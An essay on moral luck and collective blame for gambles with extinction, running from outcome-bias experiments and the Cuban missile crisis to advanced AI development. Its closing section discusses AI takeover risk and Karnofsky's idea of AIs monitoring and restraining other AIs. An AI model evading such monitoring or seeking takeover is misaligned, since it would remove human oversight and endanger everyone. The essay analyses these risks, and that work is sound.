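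I find Thomas's argument convincing, but it depends on how we should treat facts such as "I am a human and not a Martian", which is still disputed. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, describe two rival rules. Under the first, a theory gains support if it makes your own existence more likely. People who follow it tend to favour theories on which the universe is crowded, because a crowded universe has more chances to produce them. Under the second, you should reason as if you had been picked at random from a group of observers, and critics complain that the answer can depend on which group you choose. Brewer and colleagues propose a third rule that combines the two. They apply it mostly to life on other planets, but also to the Doomsday argument, which concerns how soon humanity is likely to die out.

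The dispute makes little difference after a single gamble. If Thomas is right, the survivors should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50 to 44 per cent, and if he is wrong, they should leave it at 50. Either way, they cannot conclude that the gamble was safe.

Whether we can count survival as evidence matters much more for long records. Thomas discusses an estimate based on the roughly 200,000 years our species has existed. If natural causes had a 7-in-100,000 chance of wiping us out each year, we would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long. If we can count our survival as evidence, we can be fairly confident that asteroids and volcanoes won't wipe us out soon. We have no such record for dangers we created, such as nuclear weapons, which have existed only since 1945.

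### Judging one outcome at a time

Even people who know the odds find it hard to ignore the result. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported five studies in which undergraduates read about other people's decisions, on medical treatment or bets for money, and learned how they turned out. The students understood that they had all the information the decision-maker had. They still rated the thinking as better, and the decision-maker as more competent, when the result was good. The students who were asked whether they should consider the result said they shouldn't.

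This is outcome bias, rating the same decision better or worse because of how it happened to turn out. The students' own answers support Enoch's claim about rationality, but the students were rating people's thinking, not how much blame anyone deserved.

Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), asked people directly about blame, using a story very like Nagel's about the baby in the bath. A mother is running a bath for her two-year-old son when the phone rings. She tells him to stand by the tub and leaves him for five minutes. In one version he drowns, and in the other she finds him where she left him. The researchers recruited Americans online and gave some one version and others both. They later repeated the experiment with a toymaker who doesn't test a new supplier's paint for lead. Three children die in one version, and the paint is fine in the other.

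Most of the participants who compared two such cases did not blame the unlucky person more, although philosophers have generally assumed that people would. The table shows how many of those who read both versions gave the lucky and unlucky person identical ratings.

| Identical ratings for | Bath (95 people) | Toymaker (320 people) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrongness | 89% | 89% |
| Blame | 87% | 83% |
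| Permissibility | 96% | 90% |
| Deserved punishment | 64% | 55% |

The results were different when each person read only one version. Among 196 people who read about the bath, those who learned that the boy had drowned thought his mother was more blameworthy and deserved much more punishment. To find out why, Kneer and Machery asked another 566 people what they thought the mother had known and how likely an accident had been. Those who read about the drowning put the probability at 59 per cent on average, and those who read about the happy ending put it at 47 per cent. The first group also agreed more strongly that she should have realised how dangerous it was, but the two groups hardly differed on what she had known or believed.

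So people seem to blame the unlucky mother more because the accident looks more likely in hindsight, which makes her seem more negligent. In the toymaker study, once the researchers controlled for these two judgements, the outcome no longer had a significant effect on blame, but it still had a strong effect on punishment. Similarly, in *They should have known better*, a study of a driver, most participants chose a severe punishment only if she had been negligent and the outcome was bad.

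Kneer and Machery attribute the change in people's probability estimates to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as having been more likely once it has happened. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023), Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten further experiments with 2,043 people to test whether the effect really is a bias and whether anything can be done about it. In one story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She decides that it won't flood this year and spends the flood-protection money on new kitchens. People who learned that a flood had killed a worker and his two children thought a flood had been more likely, and blamed the farmer more, than people who learned that the river had stayed low.

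When 84 people read both endings, about four in five gave the two floods probabilities within five percentage points of each other, and more than 60 per cent blamed the two farmers equally. But enough people blamed the farmers differently to leave a moderate difference in average blame, so the agreement about blame was weaker than in the earlier study.

Kneer and Skoczeń argue that if people thought a disaster made the earlier risk higher, they would give different probabilities even when they saw both endings. They conclude that the difference that appears when people see only one ending must be an error. I don't think this follows. Someone who has no idea how often a riverside farm floods should think floods more likely after hearing that it flooded. If they then hear about an identical farm that stayed dry, they have the same evidence about both farms and should give the same probability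 for both. Most participants did this, as we would expect from people who sensibly treated the outcome as evidence. Brian Hedden has defended hindsight bias on similar grounds in *Hindsight bias is not a bias*.

Even if revising the probability is reasonable, it doesn't follow that the unlucky person was more negligent. As Kneer and Machery point out, both law and ethics normally define negligence by how likely the harm was beforehand. The farmer couldn't have used the flood as evidence when she was deciding whether to prepare for it.

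These experiments give some support to the view that the twins deserve equal blame. If the guilt and resentment that Moore relies on come mostly from a belief that unlucky people were more careless, those feelings are poor evidence for his view, especially about the twins, who were equally careless by stipulation.

But the experiments can't show that Moore is wrong. Most people could be mistaken about blame, and philosophers such as Hartman have compared these cases carefully and still think outcomes matter. The participants also judged negligent parents, toymakers and farmers, who didn't realise how much danger they were creating, rather than leaders who knowingly risked eight billion lives. Many participants wanted to punish the unlucky person more even when they saw both versions. Kneer and Machery suggest this isn't puzzling, because punishment can serve purposes such as deterrence. But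 they asked how much punishment each person *deserved*, which sounds much more like a question about guilt.

A generation that survives a gamble with extinction never sees the case in which the same gamble killed everyone. Kneer and Skoczeń's results suggest ways to correct for this. Asking people to estimate the probability of harm before they learned the outcome made little difference, and getting them to imagine other outcomes helped somewhat. Having an expert state how likely the harm had been beforehand worked best. A government about to take such a gamble could at least publish its estimate of the risk first, so that people could judge the decision by something other than their own survival.

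### Near misses that make people bolder

Survivors often know more than the bare fact that they survived. Suppose the civilisation with the divided experts discovers that its machine came within a second of killing everybody. If survivors are ten times as likely to have had such a near miss when the risk is 20 per cent as when it is 0.1 per cent, the probability of the higher risk rises from 44 to about 89 per cent. A near miss should usually make people more worried.

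The researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that it often has the opposite effect. In experiments published in 2008, people judged the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. They rated the lucky manager much more like the successful one than the failed one. In another experiment, people had to decide whether to drive a rover across Mars when a storm was likely. Those who knew that the rover had already come through storms unharmed were more willing to drive, although everyone had the same figure for the chance of serious damage. They were like the guest at Dynomight's second party, who knows how many bullets are in the gun but feels safer because it didn't go off.

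Dillon and Tinsley later found, in work with Matthew Cronin, that people's response to a near miss depends on how they see it. People who see a disaster that didn't happen tend to take more risks afterwards, while those who see a disaster that almost happened tend to take more precautions. Both descriptions are true of the same event, so a government that wants to take such a risk again has a reason to prefer the first.

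### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and for nearly two weeks the United States and the Soviet Union were close to war. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even. The peaceful ending is only weak evidence against that estimate, though it can make the estimate sound exaggerated. Someone who had considered a 50 per cent risk and a 1 per cent risk equally plausible before the crisis should still give the 50 per cent figure about a one-in-three chance of being right afterwards.

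Historians have since found better evidence. On 27 October, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. Their crews didn't know it was carrying a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the submarine's captain, who was out of contact with Moscow and thought war might already have started, wanted to get the torpedo ready to fire, and a senior officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. Witnesses disagree about how close he came to using it. The story became widely known only in 2002, so for forty years most people who judged how dangerous the crisis had been didn't know about one of its most alarming episodes.

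Some of the people involved had put the outcome down to luck long before that. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy during the crisis, wrote in 1969 that it was "plain dumb luck". McNamara said "We lucked out", a remark Dupuy quotes in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020). Acheson had wanted to bomb the missile sites and thought Kennedy had got away with a weaker policy, whereas McNamara concluded that nuclear deterrence couldn't be relied on to keep the peace. Acheson had an interest in crediting luck, since it spared him from admitting that Kennedy's policy had worked. McNamara's testimony is more convincing, because he had helped to manage the crisis and could have taken some of the credit.

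The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argued in 2017 that scholars have often acknowledged the role of luck in the Cuban missile crisis without learning much from it. He thinks this makes people overconfident about how well leaders can control nuclear crises. If we treat Kennedy and Khrushchev's success in avoiding war as proof of skill, we will expect the same skills to work next time. Skill helped, but no one in Washington could have decided what happened inside a Soviet submarine that the Americans didn't know was carrying a nuclear weapon.

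The anthropic shadow does little to excuse this overconfidence, because a nuclear war in 1962 would probably have left some people alive to record it. If humanity had a 90 per cent chance of surviving such a war, then even on Ćirković and colleagues' reasoning, survivors who had faced a 50 per cent risk of war would underestimate it only slightly, at about 47 per cent.

For the decades since, Dynomight starts with a 1 per cent annual risk of nuclear war, based on one severe crisis every 25 years and a one-in-four chance that each leads to war. At that rate, we had a slightly better than even chance of getting through the next 62 years without one. Someone who was very unsure about the 1 per cent figure should now lower it to about 0.64 per cent, while someone who was almost certain of it should barely change it. Dynomight thinks we should be unsure, because the politics that might lead to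 war are so complicated. That seems right, but the calculation counts only the absence of war. If we also count the close calls, as Thomas's survivors count the eruptions that didn't kill them, the estimate could easily go back up.

Dupuy suggests that the close calls may have protected us. The world came very close to nuclear war dozens of times during the Cold War, he writes, and perhaps this kept people from becoming complacent and believing that the worst could never happen. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up the year after the Cuban crisis is some evidence for this. But a near miss can frighten only people who know about it, and for forty years hardly anyone knew about the B-59 incident. Dillon and Tinsley's results suggest that even a well-known near miss can make people bolder.

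### Warnings that don't come true

If fear helps to prevent disasters, people who warn of them will often look foolish afterwards. Dupuy quotes the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that we prophesy doom to prevent it. Jonas thought it would be the height of injustice to mock people who gave warnings because the worst never came. They may deserve credit for helping to prevent it.

Dupuy compares this with Bison Futé, the French holiday traffic service, which tells drivers how bad the roads will be if nobody changes their plans. If enough people then leave a day earlier, the traffic jam doesn't happen, and nobody thinks the forecasters were incompetent. We can check their forecasts because there are many holiday weekends and drivers sometimes ignore the advice. Warnings about extinction can't be checked this way, because we have no similar worlds that ignored them to compare with ours.

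Suppose scientists warn of a 20 per cent risk of extinction, and the government takes precautions that would reduce it to 1 per cent. Sceptics say the risk was only ever 0.1 per cent. If we initially thought the two sides were equally likely to be right, and everyone survives, the probability that the scientists were right falls from 50 per cent to 49.8 per cent. Survival is almost no evidence of who was right, because both sides expected it. It is even weaker evidence when the precautions are more effective.

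To tell prevention from luck, we have to look at what people did because of the warning and whether it would have stopped the disaster. In the Cuban crisis, Kennedy's fear of war was one reason he chose a naval blockade over the air strike that Acheson wanted, and the blockade gave Khrushchev time to back down. The Americans didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. So Kennedy's gloomy estimate may have helped prevent the war he thought so likely. But his caution didn't stop the destroyers from harassing B-59. The peaceful ending owed something to both prevention and luck, and I doubt anyone could say how much it owed to each.

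Jonas's point doesn't vindicate everyone who has predicted the end of the world, because some of the dangers were never real. We should judge people who give such warnings as we judge the gamblers, by the evidence they had at the time. Teller was right to ask whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, even though it turned out that it couldn't.

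## Whose luck, whose blame: individuals within a gambling generation

Kennedy, the sailors who dropped practice depth charges on the Soviet submarine B-59, and a schoolteacher in Ohio all belonged to the generation that survived the Cuban missile crisis, but they can hardly all deserve the same blame for the risk of nuclear war. In any real gamble, a few people decide, many help a little, some object, and others are too young to take part. Talk of "the survivors" obscures these differences by suggesting a single gambler.

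### Can a generation gamble?

Some groups do make choices of their own. Collins, in *Collective Responsibility and International Relations*, argues that a group is an agent if its members commit themselves to a shared decision procedure, the procedure depends on their input but works differently from how any of them decides alone, and they carry out the results on the group's behalf. Even five friends who talk until they agree on lunch can qualify, and they may choose pizza that none of them wanted. States and most companies easily qualify. To deserve blame, a group must also let its members raise moral reasons when it decides, and Collins compares a state that rules such reasons out to a psychopath.

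"The affluent" and "humanity" have no procedure for deciding anything, and Collins concludes that "the West" has none either. The affluent as a group can't be blamed for failing to organise themselves, because a group that isn't yet an agent can't act, and so can't have failed to become one. Collins therefore disagrees with a 1999 United Nations report that held "the international community as a whole" partly responsible for the fall of Srebrenica. A loose collection of states could not bear such responsibility, although the Security Council could.

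A generation is like the affluent in this respect, and it also includes babies. The twin civilisations are simpler, because each has leaders who decide for everyone, so we can treat each as a state. Luck in results then raises the same questions about the state as about a single reckless person. It also raises new questions about its members, because what each is to blame for may depend on what the others do.

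### A thousand barrels of fuel

Suppose the gamble involves a machine that becomes more dangerous the more fuel it holds. A thousand people each sell it one barrel, and each barrel adds a 1-in-6,000 chance of extinction, for a total of one in six. Ten officials then decide whether to switch it on, and any of them can veto the plan. A hundred people protest outside and sell nothing. Everyone knows the odds, and the sellers expect the officials to go ahead.

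With eight billion lives at stake, even the 1 in 6,000 chance of extinction from each barrel adds about 1.3 million expected deaths. Each official could have prevented the whole risk, so each answers for all 1.3 billion expected deaths. Each official's blame isn't cut to a tenth just because there are ten of them. Zimmerman, for one, denies that blame comes in a fixed amount and that one person's share therefore shrinks whenever someone else is also at fault.

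The table uses the same rough scale as before, with one point of blame for each expected death. If outcomes matter, people also get a tenth of a point for each actual death they are to blame for. The figures are in millions of points.

| | World survives | World ends: equal blame | World ends: sellers answer for a share of the deaths | World ends: sellers answer for all the deaths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
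| Each seller | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.13 | 801 |
| Each official | 1,333 | 1,333 | 2,133 | 2,133 |
| Each protester | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column follows the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who holds that anyone who intentionally takes part in a collective wrong is accountable for all of it, regardless of how much difference they made. On that view, extinction multiplies a seller's blame by about 600 and an official's by only 1.6. An official deserves a thousand times as much blame as a seller if the world survives, but less than three times as much if it ends. This is hard to believe, because extinction doesn't make selling a barrel any more like giving the order.

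Collins and de Haan (2021), in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, also think Kutz goes too far. In one of their examples, three siblings set out to protect the youngest child in the family from a bully. Two tell him off, but the eldest surprises them by beating him up. Kutz would hold all three accountable for the beating, though perhaps to different degrees. Collins and de Haan think people are to blame for each other's actions to the extent that they share intentions, influence one another and know that they do. The officials, who talked the plan over and agreed on it, are to blame for one another's decisions as well as their own. The sellers are strangers who want the money, so each is to blame for little more than her own contribution.

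Dividing the blame has a well-known drawback. Indiana University's *Who is responsible* illustrates it with Shirley Jackson's story about a village of some 300 people who stone a neighbour to death. If each villager gets 1/300 of the blame, nobody seems guilty of murder, and a killer could avoid guilt by recruiting helpers. Recruiting helpers would be less effective in the case of extinction, since a thousandth of eight billion deaths is still eight million. But if everybody contributed to the gamble, each person's share would be a single death.

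### Guilt that depends on strangers

Story (2019), in *Interpersonal Moral Luck and Normative Entanglement*, describes a woman, Robin, who agrees to help rob a bank. She leaves her car nearby for the getaway and goes to the countryside, where nobody can reach her. If her accomplices go ahead, she is partly to blame for a robbery, but if they lose their nerve, there is no robbery to blame her for, even though she has done the same thing either way. Story calls this interpersonal moral luck, meaning that other people's moral choices affect how much blame someone deserves in a way that person can't control.

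The sellers are in Robin's position. On the equal-blame view, a seller deserves the same blame whatever the officials decide, because she made the same sale with the same expectations. If results add to guilt, hers depends on chance and on what ten strangers decide. Someone who holds this view will probably blame her least if an official vetoes the plan, more if the machine runs and everyone survives, and most if everyone dies.

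It depends on the other sellers too. If the machine had run on her barrel alone, she would have had a 1-in-6,000 chance of helping to kill everyone. Because 999 other people also sold barrels, that chance is 1 in 6. If she answers only for her share of the deaths, the other sellers don't change her expected extra blame, because she is a thousand times as likely to have deaths to answer for but has a thousandth as many. If she answers for all the deaths, her expected extra blame is a thousand times as great.

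Khoury argues in *Individual and Collective Responsibility* that individuals should not be blamed for what their groups do. A member's contribution could be the same whether or not the group went on to act, so blaming her only when it does would let outcome luck affect her blame, which he rejects. He would blame people only for their own part, though he allows that they may have a duty to respond to harm their group has done.

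If the accounts of B-59 are right, Arkhipov helped to prevent a nuclear war during the Cuban crisis. On the greater-blame view, he may also have saved some American officers from sharing the guilt for that war, because they had ordered the harassment of Soviet submarines. They had no idea he existed. It seems more natural to say that he saved many lives but did not change how careful those officers had been.

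Collins and de Haan's case of Willing Willy shows that it matters which group someone falls in with, but it doesn't support the greater-blame view. Willy goes along with whatever his group does, which is stealing a wallet in one version and genocide in another. It would be bizarre to blame him equally for both. Collins and de Haan conclude that the harm a group does sets upper and lower limits on how much blame a member can deserve, and that facts about the member's own agency settle where he falls between them. But Willy presumably knows what he is helping with, and going along with genocide shows far more disregard for people than going along with a theft. The sellers in the two civilisations knew exactly the same things, so Willy's case gives no reason to blame them more when the machine kills everyone.

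Story argues that interpersonal luck can give someone a special right to object to another person's wrongdoing. Marianne, for example, brings an acquaintance she knows to be a scoundrel to a friend's party, and he starts stealing the friend's electronics. Any guest could object, but Marianne has a special right to tell him to stop because his theft would make her more blameworthy. By the same reasoning, the sellers could demand that the officials use their veto, since otherwise the sellers would be partly guilty. But that complaint is feeble compared with the objection that the officials might kill everyone, which anybody could make.

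### The protester who gets rich

Suppose the machine works, and one of the protesters becomes as rich as everyone else. She may no longer seem innocent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* reports Joel Feinberg's observation that people in close-knit groups sometimes accept liability for each other's wrongs because they have a large "community of interest", in which each person's welfare depends on everybody's. This could be a reason for her to help pay to make the machine safe. But owing that money would not show that she was to blame, because people can owe money for things that were not their fault, as Feinberg's hiker example shows.

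If benefiting from the gamble made the protester guilty, it would do so only where the gamble succeeded. A protester whose civilisation survived would then be more to blame than one whose civilisation was destroyed and who therefore gained nothing. Even people who believe in outcome luck should find that absurd.

A better argument is that she belongs to the state that took the gamble. Story mentions a footnote in which Nagel suggests that Americans who opposed the Vietnam War were still implicated in it as citizens. On Collins's account, a protester who accepts the state's laws is usually a member of it in the sense that matters for its agency, while committed anarchists and young children are not. But Collins also holds that a state's responsibility is distinct from that of its members, so belonging to a guilty state doesn't by itself make anyone guilty. Khoury suggests that a member who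 votes against a policy may not be responsible for it. She could still be responsible for having joined the group, but most people never chose to join their state.

If a protester's taxes paid for the fuel, she did contribute, but she probably deserves little or no blame, because she would have gone to prison for refusing to pay and her protest showed that she cared about the people at risk. Someone who signed a petition against the machine but also bought shares in it would be much more like the sellers.

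### "They would have done it anyway"

An engineer thinks the gamble is indefensible but joins the project to make it safer. She says the officials would have gone ahead without her, and the risk would have been one in five instead of one in six. If she is right, joining prevents about 270 million expected deaths, which is far more good than the protesters do.

Her claim that others would have gone ahead does little by itself to excuse her. A seller could also say that another dealer would have supplied the barrel if she had refused. If that excused the seller, it would excuse all thousand sellers, as long as enough dealers were waiting. As in Talbert's shark case, a seller can show complete disregard for people's lives even when her choice makes no difference.

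The reduction in risk counts in the engineer's favor. If she had good evidence that joining would reduce the risk, and no better way to prevent the gamble, she was right to join, and it is hard to see why a bad result should make her guilty. Even Lang holds only wrongdoers liable for how things turn out.

But her reasons are easy to abuse. Her presence might reassure officials who would otherwise have lost their nerve. Or she might have taken the job anyway for the salary, and then her hopes for safety hardly excuse her. Story says that working for a shady company or government is morally risky because it exposes people to guilt for what their colleagues do. She also has more influence than a seller. Collins and de Haan say that if a person could reasonably have influenced someone else not to contribute to a harm and didn't try, her blame extends to that contribution. An engineer who could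 have persuaded one official to use the veto, but kept quiet to protect her position, may deserve more blame than any of the sellers.

### Born after the machine was built

Nobody born after 1945 had any part in inventing nuclear weapons. Similarly, a child born fifty years after a civilisation builds a machine that could end the world inherits the danger without having helped create it. She has worse luck in her circumstances than people born before anyone had that power, but she bears no guilt.

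The state may still be guilty after everyone who built the machine has died. Khoury thinks that groups, like individuals, become less to blame for a past action as the attitudes behind it fade. He imagines a carmaker that cheats on emissions tests and then, over decades, apologises, compensates people and becomes a model of environmental responsibility. Although it is still the same company, it is less to blame for the cheating than it was. By this standard, a state that keeps the machine ready for the same reasons it was built is as much to blame as it was then.

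When the child grows up, she may vote for governments that maintain the machine, or take a job running it. Dismantling it might be dangerous if a rival state has one too, so keeping it for a while is not always wrong. Most citizens leave such matters to the authorities. Gardiner's *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future* proposes a model of "delegated responsibility" for problems like climate change. He thinks existing institutions help each generation exploit later ones on such problems, perhaps unintentionally. If people delegate responsibility for preventing extinction, they presumably have to notice when the institutions aren't doing the job. A citizen who never asks whether they are is at fault, but much less so than an official who knows the odds and keeps the machine running.

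### Ordinary people and powerful ones

McKinnon, who proposed the crime of postericide, says that the greenhouse gas emissions which endanger us are not wrongful when they come from "ordinary people going about their daily lives", but that people and organisations with unusual influence can act wrongly by creating a danger of near extinction. She gives no argument for this distinction, but many readers will agree with it, perhaps because each ordinary person's contribution is so small.

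Even a tiny share of an enormous risk can be as large as a risk we would never let one person impose on another. Suppose a one-in-six risk of extinction came from something everybody did, such as heating their homes, and all eight billion people contributed equally. Each person would add a sixth of an expected death, as Shooter did when he played Russian roulette with his sleeping housemate.

If ordinary people do no wrong, it must be for some other reason. Shooter knew what he was doing and could have put the gun down without giving anything up. Someone heating a house may not know about the danger, and may have no other way to keep warm. McKinnon dates the emissions from about 1750, and for most of the time since, hardly anyone could have known their effect on the climate. One household's restraint might also change nothing if the danger depends on crossing a threshold that everyone else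 will cross anyway, although that excuse has the same weakness as the seller's.

These excuses usually fail for the powerful, who can find out more and can change what everyone else is able to do. A government can replace the fuel that heats people's homes, while a tenant can only turn the heating down. McKinnon's distinction is therefore a good guide, but influence matters mainly because it tends to bring knowledge and alternatives. The barrel sellers are ordinary people doing ordinary business, but they act wrongly because they know the odds and could easily refuse. Someone who knew about the danger and still heated an outdoor pool all winter would also have a poor excuse.

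### Is the generation to blame?

For the twins, "the generation is to blame" is misleading because it spreads blame across eight billion people when most of it belongs to a few officials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) quotes H. D. Lewis, who in 1948 called collective responsibility "barbarous" because he thought nobody could be guilty of what other people did. Lewis would be right to object to blaming the protesters.

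Blame is harder to assign when nobody is gravely at fault. Suppose a hundred departments each check one part of the machine, each reasonably relies on the others, and nobody adds up the risks. Collins thinks a state can be responsible for something when none of its members is, so she could blame the state here. *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019) rejects this possibility and explains collective responsibility through what individuals do. On that view, we would look to whoever designed the system of checks. That is sensible, but the designers might have made only a small and understandable mistake, and the state would still have failed to do something it could have done.

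A generation has no departments and no system of checks, so we can't blame it in this way. We could still say it is to blame if most of its adults were slightly careless and their carelessness added up to a one-in-six risk of extinction. That can be true even when no member is gravely to blame, but it means only that a great many people each deserve a little blame, and not that some further culprit deserves a lot.

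Smiley, in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, would resist this conclusion. She agrees that groups can't intend or act in the way that the usual idea of moral responsibility requires, but thinks we should ask instead whether they can produce bad things and be blamed for them. A generation certainly can produce bad things, but judging it by what it produces makes luck more important, because the destroyed generation produced eight billion deaths and the survivors produced none. Smiley's approach could condemn the survivors if the risk itself counts as a bad thing, but it is doubtful that a risk harms anyone if the disaster never happens. To blame survivors for a gamble that did no damage, we have to look at what they knew and how little they cared, and only people, or groups organised well enough to make decisions, can know or care about anything.

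## Judging a gamble still under way: advanced AI

If the development of advanced AI is an extinction gamble, people have to judge it before anyone knows how it will end. The four answers about the twin civilisations differ in how much they let anyone say at this stage.

If a company's leaders are knowingly exposing everyone to an unjustified risk of extinction, someone who thinks the twins deserve equal blame can say today that the leaders already deserve all the blame they ever will for doing so. Someone who thinks such a risk wrongs the people exposed to it can also say now that the company has wronged them. Those who think deaths add to guilt can set only a minimum level of blame now, based on the expected deaths, because any actual deaths would add to it. On the retrospective view, we can say only that a judgement will come later.

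A verdict reached before we know the outcome can't be distorted by it, and may still change what people do. But to reach one, we need to know how large the risk is and whether anything justifies it. We could stipulate both for the twins, but we can't for AI.

### The odds that developers give

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to the Associated Press report *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) puts his probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. The one-in-four remark doesn't support the top of that range, since the future could go very badly without humans going extinct.

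Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has put the probability that AI "could kill humans" within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). That wording leaves open how many. Anthropic itself warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its IPO prospectus.

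These figures are much vaguer than one in six, but high enough to matter. If only a tenth of the futures Amodei fears ended in extinction, the risk would be 2.5 per cent, or 200 million expected deaths. This risk is above the 2 per cent that Aaronson said he would accept.

Many people think the danger is far smaller, or imaginary. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, discusses reasons for doubt. Intelligence may be a collection of separate abilities rather than a single quantity that can keep increasing, in which case "superintelligence" may not be a coherent idea. Critics such as Gary Marcus doubt that making language models larger will teach them to plan. Developers may also run out of human writing to train the models on.

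The three philosophers answer that AI of roughly human ability could be used to improve AI further. They add that millions of AIs no smarter than humans could threaten us if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. The doubt about planning also looks weaker now that AI agents carry out long tasks on their own.

If the sceptics are right, building more powerful models never put humanity in danger of extinction. That would help defend a developer against blame if they had good evidence for the sceptics' view, but it would do little to excuse one who believed the risk was 10 per cent and went ahead. Such a developer would be like Beth in Rowe's example, who fires a blank thinking it might be a bullet.

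### Joining the race to make it safer

Others accept that the danger is real but think the risk is justified. Some point to the lives that AI might save, as Bostrom does in his comparison with surgery. Anthropic's main reason is different. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes its founders as saying that they started the company largely to "help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, Anthropic calls its strategy a "bet" that taking part in AI development and trying to shape it is better than staying out.

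This is the argument of the engineer who joins a dangerous project to make it safer, and it depends on how Anthropic changes the risk. Suppose the risk of extinction would be 10 per cent without the company. If its safety work reduces that to 9 per cent, taking part prevents 80 million expected deaths. If its models lead rivals to move faster and the risk rises to 11 per cent, taking part adds 80 million.

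Amodei's and Hubinger's figures are estimates of the total danger, so we can't use them to judge which of these is closer to the truth. For that, we need an estimate of how the danger would change if the company stopped. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in believing the more flattering answer. At least one of its researchers came to reject that answer. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, saying that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

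### "A wiser and more coordinated civilization"

Anthropic also concedes in *Claude's Constitution* that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing advanced AI quite differently, with more caution, less commercial pressure and more attention to the moral status of AI systems. It says that competition, limited time and immature science affect how well it can do right by Claude and the rest of the world, but adds, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless." It then apologises to Claude for any costs it is unnecessarily imposing, if Claude turns out to have interests that matter morally.

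Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and Anthropic has explained in writing why the world should be more careful, so it can't claim later that it never thought about the danger. But its admission is that civilisation as a whole is acting unwisely, which doesn't imply that Anthropic is doing wrong. Its own choice could still be the best one available in an unwise civilisation, just as a doctor can think that a better hospital would do things differently and still be right to operate tonight. On Zimmerman's thesis that blame must begin with something the agent believed to be wrong, the admission wouldn't make Anthropic blameworthy.

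The doctor, however, may have had no part in making the hospital what it is, whereas Anthropic is one of the companies whose rivalry creates the competition it regrets. Selling shares to the public seems likely to increase the commercial pressure. The company can reply that it needs money to have any influence, and Ortutay notes that it presents the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks.

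We can assess a company's appeal to competition by asking whether it would slow down if its rivals did. If it would, competition explains its conduct. If it would continue at the same speed, competition no more excuses it than ignorance excuses someone who would have done the same thing with full knowledge. Swenson reports that some heads of AI companies have supported slowing down so that safety measures can catch up, but such support is easy to give when there is no agreement to sign.

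It is also unclear what taking "full responsibility" could involve. It can't mean paying for the worst outcome, because Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. It could mean accepting blame, but the company can do that before any disaster happens.

Candour therefore seems to make little difference to how much blame Anthropic deserves for the gamble itself. It is much better than concealment, because it gives other people a reason to object while that might still help. But it also makes inaction harder to excuse, because a company that says the world needs more caution acts against its own stated judgement if it passes up a real chance to bring that about.

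### Two essays on dignity and luck

In a 2022 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the dangers of AI, proposed a way to judge how people were handling AI without waiting for the result. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the essay, summarises his position. According to this summary, he thinks humanity is very likely doomed because nobody has a plausible plan for making advanced AI safe. He also thinks people should still try to increase the log odds of survival, by adopting an attitude he called "dying with dignity".

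If *p* is the probability of survival, the log odds are:

log₂[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

Each doubling of the odds of survival adds one unit, called a bit. A project that raises the chance of survival from 50 to 67 per cent is worth one bit, and so is one that raises it from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

On this measure, a generation's score depends on how it changed its chances of survival, not on whether it survived. Suppose each twin had a 99 per cent chance of surviving without the gamble. Taking a separate one-in-six risk reduces this to 82.5 per cent, a loss of about 4.4 bits for each. In this respect the measure fits the view that they deserve equal blame.

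It would be a strange measure of how much blame they deserve, though. With eight billion people alive, raising the chance of survival from 50 to 67 per cent prevents about 1.3 billion expected deaths, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent prevents about 8 million, yet both count as one bit. That makes sense if the aim is to keep people working when their efforts seem hopeless, but not if it is to decide how much to blame a careless company. The reply accepts the goal for the sake of argument but rejects the attitude as depressing and unlikely to help. Its title recommends a card player's approach instead, working out which cards could still win the game and playing for those.

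Karnofsky (2023), in *Success without dignity*, argued that humanity might survive even if it handled AI badly. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10 per cent even if the field of AI existential risk stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He thought "Luck could be enough" should be our starting assumption, because a takeover is a fairly specific event and he had seen no decisive argument that it was certain.

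In Karnofsky's story, luck helps in two ways. AI of roughly human ability might be easy to make safe with simple precautions, such as training some AIs to look for dangers in others. These safe AIs might then greatly outnumber dangerous ones and help people study, monitor and restrain them. Karnofsky was somewhat encouraged that companies in 2023 trained their models mostly on existing text, with very little reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He guessed that this would change for the worse. Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so that part of his case for optimism is out of date.

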